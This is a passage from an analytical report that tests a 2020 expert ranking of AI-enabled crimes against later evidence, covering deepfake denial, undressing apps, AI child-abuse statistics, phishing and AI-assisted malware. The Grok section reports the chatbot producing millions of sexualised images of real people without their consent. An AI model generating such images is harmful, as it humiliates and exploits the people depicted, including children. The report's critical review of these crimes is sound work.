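The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. This excuse becomes more plausible as the public hears more about deepfakes, so a politician can benefit from deepfakes without anyone making one.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation, in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report of a politician's real scandal or watched video of it. Some then saw a false claim of misinformation that the researchers had written for the politician. One version stressed that nobody can tell any more what is true, and another accused the politician's opponents of a smear. The researchers then compared support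 for the politician with that among participants who had seen a different response or none.

Both versions raised support when the evidence was a written report, and they worked better than an apology or silence. They had little or no effect when the evidence was a video. The false claims also didn't lower people's general trust in the media. These results fit the prediction poorly, because deepfakes were supposed to undermine recordings, and politicians could call written stories fake long before deepfakes existed. However, the results came out in early 2024, before convincing video generators were widely available, and viewers who have since seen many good fakes may be readier to accept the excuse.

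Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much to older forms of denial. They think a denial's success depends mainly on whether the public already trusts the person making it, and journalists can still check a recording against other footage and witnesses.

That kind of checking was possible in India in 2023, though it took months. In April of that year, leaked audio clips seemed to show Palanivel Thiagarajan, the finance minister of Tamil Nadu, accusing members of his own party of corruption. He called the clips fabrications and pointed to what machines could now generate. The news site Rest of World asked independent experts to examine two of them. The experts could not determine whether the first was genuine, but they judged the second authentic. By the time the site published these findings in July, Thiagarajan had lost the finance ministry and moved to a less powerful post, so he gained little,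 if anything, from calling the clips fake.

Ordinary viewers also reject genuine footage without prompting from politicians. Twomey and colleagues analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first months of 2022. Users called real media fake in 60 of them and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. Many of the false accusations concerned a video of Vladimir Putin in which his hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A flaw in the video caused the effect, but some users took it as proof that he was ill or in hiding. Another 85 tweets expressed general doubt about footage from the war.

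These figures show that such distrust exists, but they exaggerate how common it is. The researchers collected only tweets that contained the word "deepfake", so every writer already had fakery in mind. They also left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian. Some of the accusations came from conspiracy theorists, who would probably have found another reason to reject the footage if deepfakes did not exist.

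Experiments give some evidence that knowing about deepfakes makes people more suspicious of all media. In a small German study that Simon and Altay describe, people who watched a deepfake and then learned it was fake rated all types of media as less credible. Participants saw only one short clip, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted. Twomey and colleagues cite another experiment in which training helped people recognise deepfakes but made them 9 per cent worse at recognising genuine videos. This is a problem for governments, because the most successful defence so far has been to warn people in advance. Ukraine's warning helped its citizens reject the Zelensky video within minutes, but similar warnings could also make them doubt a real address from their president.

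## How deepfakes compare with other AI crimes

The delegates' examples of impersonation included fraud and political smears but not sexual deepfakes, which were already the most common kind. The Independent credited its figure of 96 per cent for the sexual share to research from June 2020, but the number almost certainly comes from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection software and published a count of 14,678 deepfake videos in autumn 2019. Deeptrace counted only videos and found many of them on deepfake pornography sites, so 96 per cent may be somewhat too high for deepfakes in general, though no other use came close.

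### Why the delegates passed over sexual deepfakes

The closest entry in the study was AI-assisted stalking, a category that also covered domestic abuse and coercive relationships and ranked in the lowest group. Griffin and his co-authors wrote that such crimes can be extremely damaging, but that delegates rated the harm low because each crime targets one person, with "no meaningful scope for operating at scale". Delegates rated the harm of large-scale blackmail as only average for much the same reason.

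Sexual deepfakes probably went unmentioned because of this assumption, though nobody can be sure without a record of the discussions. The workshop took place in February 2019, four months before the release of DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Until then a forger usually needed many pictures of the victim and some technical skill, so it was reasonable to think of the crime as one that a man with a grudge committed against one woman. That view was less reasonable by August 2020, but the authors were reporting ratings they had already collected.

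### Undressing apps and Grok

Apps that undress people in photographs made the crime quick and cheap. The user uploads one picture, and an image generator replaces the clothes with an invented body. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. Some charge for each picture, which is the "crime as a service" that Caldwell described in 2020. Pupils have used the same technology to make and share nude pictures of girls at their schools.

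The delegates seem to have thought of scale as one criminal reaching many victims, as in phishing. Undressing apps scale differently, because they equip many offenders who may each target only one victim.

The largest known burst of such images came from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, and many used it to undress people or put them in sexual poses. According to The Independent, X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and on 14 January added technical limits on undressing people. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 per cent, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, but its count included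 men and children. Just under 2 million of those images showed women, which is close to the Times estimate.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from Grok's 4.6 million images and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that CCDH's broad definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and that Musk reposted a picture of himself in a bikini. CCDH also didn't look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the people in these images may not exist. The group's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is even less certain, because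 it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample.

Even if nine tenths of the 3 million images were harmless, the remaining 300,000 would be about 20 times the number of deepfake videos that Deeptrace found across the internet in 2019. The comparison is rough because images are easier to make than videos, but it shows that the crime can operate at scale.

### Counting AI-generated child abuse images

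Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material have also risen, but the biggest published numbers are misleading. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States, received 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the reports for 2025. It had been scanning its training data for known abuse images, and it told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Many did not concern abuse at all, because Amazon had set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to NCMEC's reporting form, where companies tick a single "Generative AI" box for very different reasons. NCMEC's *The Work Never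 Stops* (2026) breaks down the reports from everyone else.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users altering or engaging with abuse files through AI, without text prompts | more than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to say what it was | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | more than 12,000 |
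| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | more than 3,000 |

These figures add up to about 330,000, some 70,000 short of the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports with too little detail at more than 200,000, which would account for the difference.

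Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) highlights a worldwide rise of 8,411 per cent in reports of AI-generated abuse material. The figure comes from one American reporting system, where reports rose from 4,700 to 400,000, and only some of the 400,000 concern AI-generated images.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation whose analysts assess the material themselves, has better evidence. It found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images, against roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Harder searching could hardly explain the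 jump in videos, although it does lead analysts to find more.

Some of this material shows children who do not exist, so it is not a deepfake, though it is still criminal. But the videos often show real children whom the analysts can recognise. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims from 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. Some blackmailers make a fake nude of a child who has refused to send a real one. In Britain, under-18s filed 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, more than the 397 filed in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* warns that these figures do not show that AI created all the images.

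### What the omission means for the ranking

Sexual deepfakes support the headline version of the claim, that deepfakes are the most serious AI crime. They did more damage than the delegates foresaw, and did it sooner than political deepfakes.

The delegates, however, ranked impersonation, which Griffin and his co-authors considered dangerous because people trust what they see and hear. A sexual deepfake can do harm without deceiving anyone. A boy who shares a fake nude of a classmate usually knows it is fake, and everyone who receives it may know too, but she is still humiliated. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, says in Loughborough University's *GROK CONTROVERSY* (2026) that being synthetic does not make an image less damaging to its victim. A general distrust of recordings, the defence that Griffin and his co-authors thought most likely, would not help such a victim.

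The omission therefore counts against the study as a forecast. The delegates overlooked the most widespread crime in this field, probably because of an assumption that turned out to be wrong. The omission is weaker evidence against ranking impersonation above the other crimes on the list, since the argument for that ranking never depended on pornography. But if sexual deepfakes had been a separate entry, they might well have ranked above impersonation. They do severe harm, need only one photograph, and nearly always achieve the offender's aim, which counts as profit under the study's definition, whereas most attempts at fraud presumably fail.

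The hardest rating to guess is how difficult the crime is to stop. One company ran Grok and could restrict it within days. Yet IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found sexualised deepfakes there in June. Other undressing services use image models that anyone can download. In January 2026 the British government said it would criminalise creating sexual deepfakes without consent. Buckley welcomed this but expected enforcement to be the difficult part, because police need the technical means to show who made an image.

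### Which misuses reach the news

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google's Jigsaw unit, is the widest comparison of actual cases. It classifies 191 reported cases from January 2023 to March 2024 by the tactics involved, and one case could involve several. Impersonation was the most common tactic, with 56 mentions. Like impersonation, fake online personas (48), sexual images of adults without consent (24), other altered likenesses of real people (20) and child abuse material (10) manipulate human likeness. Together, these tactics account for about three fifths of the 258 mentions of tactics that exploit generative AI's capabilities. The share falls to 43 per cent without the fake personas, which do not imitate a real person.

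The impersonators mostly wanted to commit fraud (22 mentions) or sway opinion (20). The delegates had imagined both uses, so the review supports their account of what criminals would do with the technology. But it contradicts their view of crimes against individuals, because people used the sexual images of adults to make money (11) more often than to harass someone (8).

The review is much weaker evidence that impersonation deserved first place. The researchers collected media reports using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and by searching for keywords that included "deepfake" but not "phishing". Journalists also have much more reason to report an AI imitation of a president than another well-worded phishing email. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press prefers sensational incidents, and that their data may miss covert attacks, such as those that use AI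 to disguise malicious code.

A count of cases also does not measure how serious each one was. In the review, the $25 million fraud at Arup counts as one case, and so does the campaign website of a Philadelphia sheriff, on which consultants had posted favourable news stories invented by AI. The review covers only generative AI, so it cannot be used to compare impersonation with a crime such as using a driverless car as a weapon.

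### Driverless vehicles, phishing and cyberattacks

No attack with a driverless vehicle is publicly known to have taken place by late 2026, even though robotaxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. The delegates put this crime near the top partly because it would spare terrorists from having to recruit drivers, but most recent attackers have acted alone and been willing to drive. On New Year's Day 2025 a man killed 14 people in New Orleans with a rented pickup truck, which he steered around a police car. The delegates had thought such attacks would be easy to stop with barriers, but the city was replacing the street's bollards at the time. Of the crimes in the high group, this one has materialized least so far, though the forecast period runs until 2034 or 2035.

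The prediction about tailored phishing has held up better. The delegates expected AI to write messages that exploited each recipient's circumstances, which used to take human fraudsters time. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 101 volunteers. An AI system searched for public information about each person and wrote a tailored email. Of those who received one, 54 per cent clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary junk mail. The sample was small and the experiment measured clicks rather than thefts, but the result shows that the crime had become achievable and that automation did not make the emails less persuasive.

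The proceeds of tailored phishing are harder to determine. Victims rarely know whether a person or a machine wrote an email, and Janus (2026), in *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes personalised campaigns but gives no figures for them. Phishing and impersonation also overlap. The Arup thieves used written messages as well as a fake meeting, so it would be arbitrary to attribute the whole loss to the deepfake.

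Learning-based cyberattacks, in which software probes many systems at once and adapts to the weaknesses of each, ranked in the medium group. Delegates thought them harmful and profitable but were less certain that criminals could carry them out. That doubt is now out of date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had sent a delegate to the workshop, assessed in January 2024 that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. By 2026 Janus was describing criminals who use AI to automate attacks as well as the tools for them, and who use compromised AI accounts to stay anonymous. She works for a company that secures AI systems and gives no count of such attacks, so her account is better evidence that they happen than of how common they are.

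A fresh panel would therefore have to rate these attacks as more achievable, and perhaps as harder to stop too.

Some malicious software now uses AI while it runs, which can help it get past traditional security scanners. Janus gives the example of LameHug, a data-stealing program that uses a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write its commands. Another of her examples, the ransomware PromptLock, turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

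If the delegates met again today, cyberattacks would be the most likely of these three crimes to compete with impersonation for first place, but there is no common measure that would settle the ranking. The FBI's loss figures for AI-related complaints depend on what victims notice, and a company that loses data to an automated attack may never learn that AI was involved.

### Later assessments by experts

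No later expert panel appears to have ranked impersonation against the same range of AI crimes. The closest comparison is *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, a statement of priorities by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It lists three AI abilities that worry the institute: generating realistic audio, video and images; planning complex attacks; and acting for long periods without supervision. Impersonation falls under the first, and the institute expects it to include live exchanges with the victim, much as Griffin and his co-authors did in 2020.

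The institute does not rank the three by severity. It also lists abilities rather than crimes, and a single fraud could use all three, with software agents choosing the victims, planning the approach and then speaking in a cloned voice.
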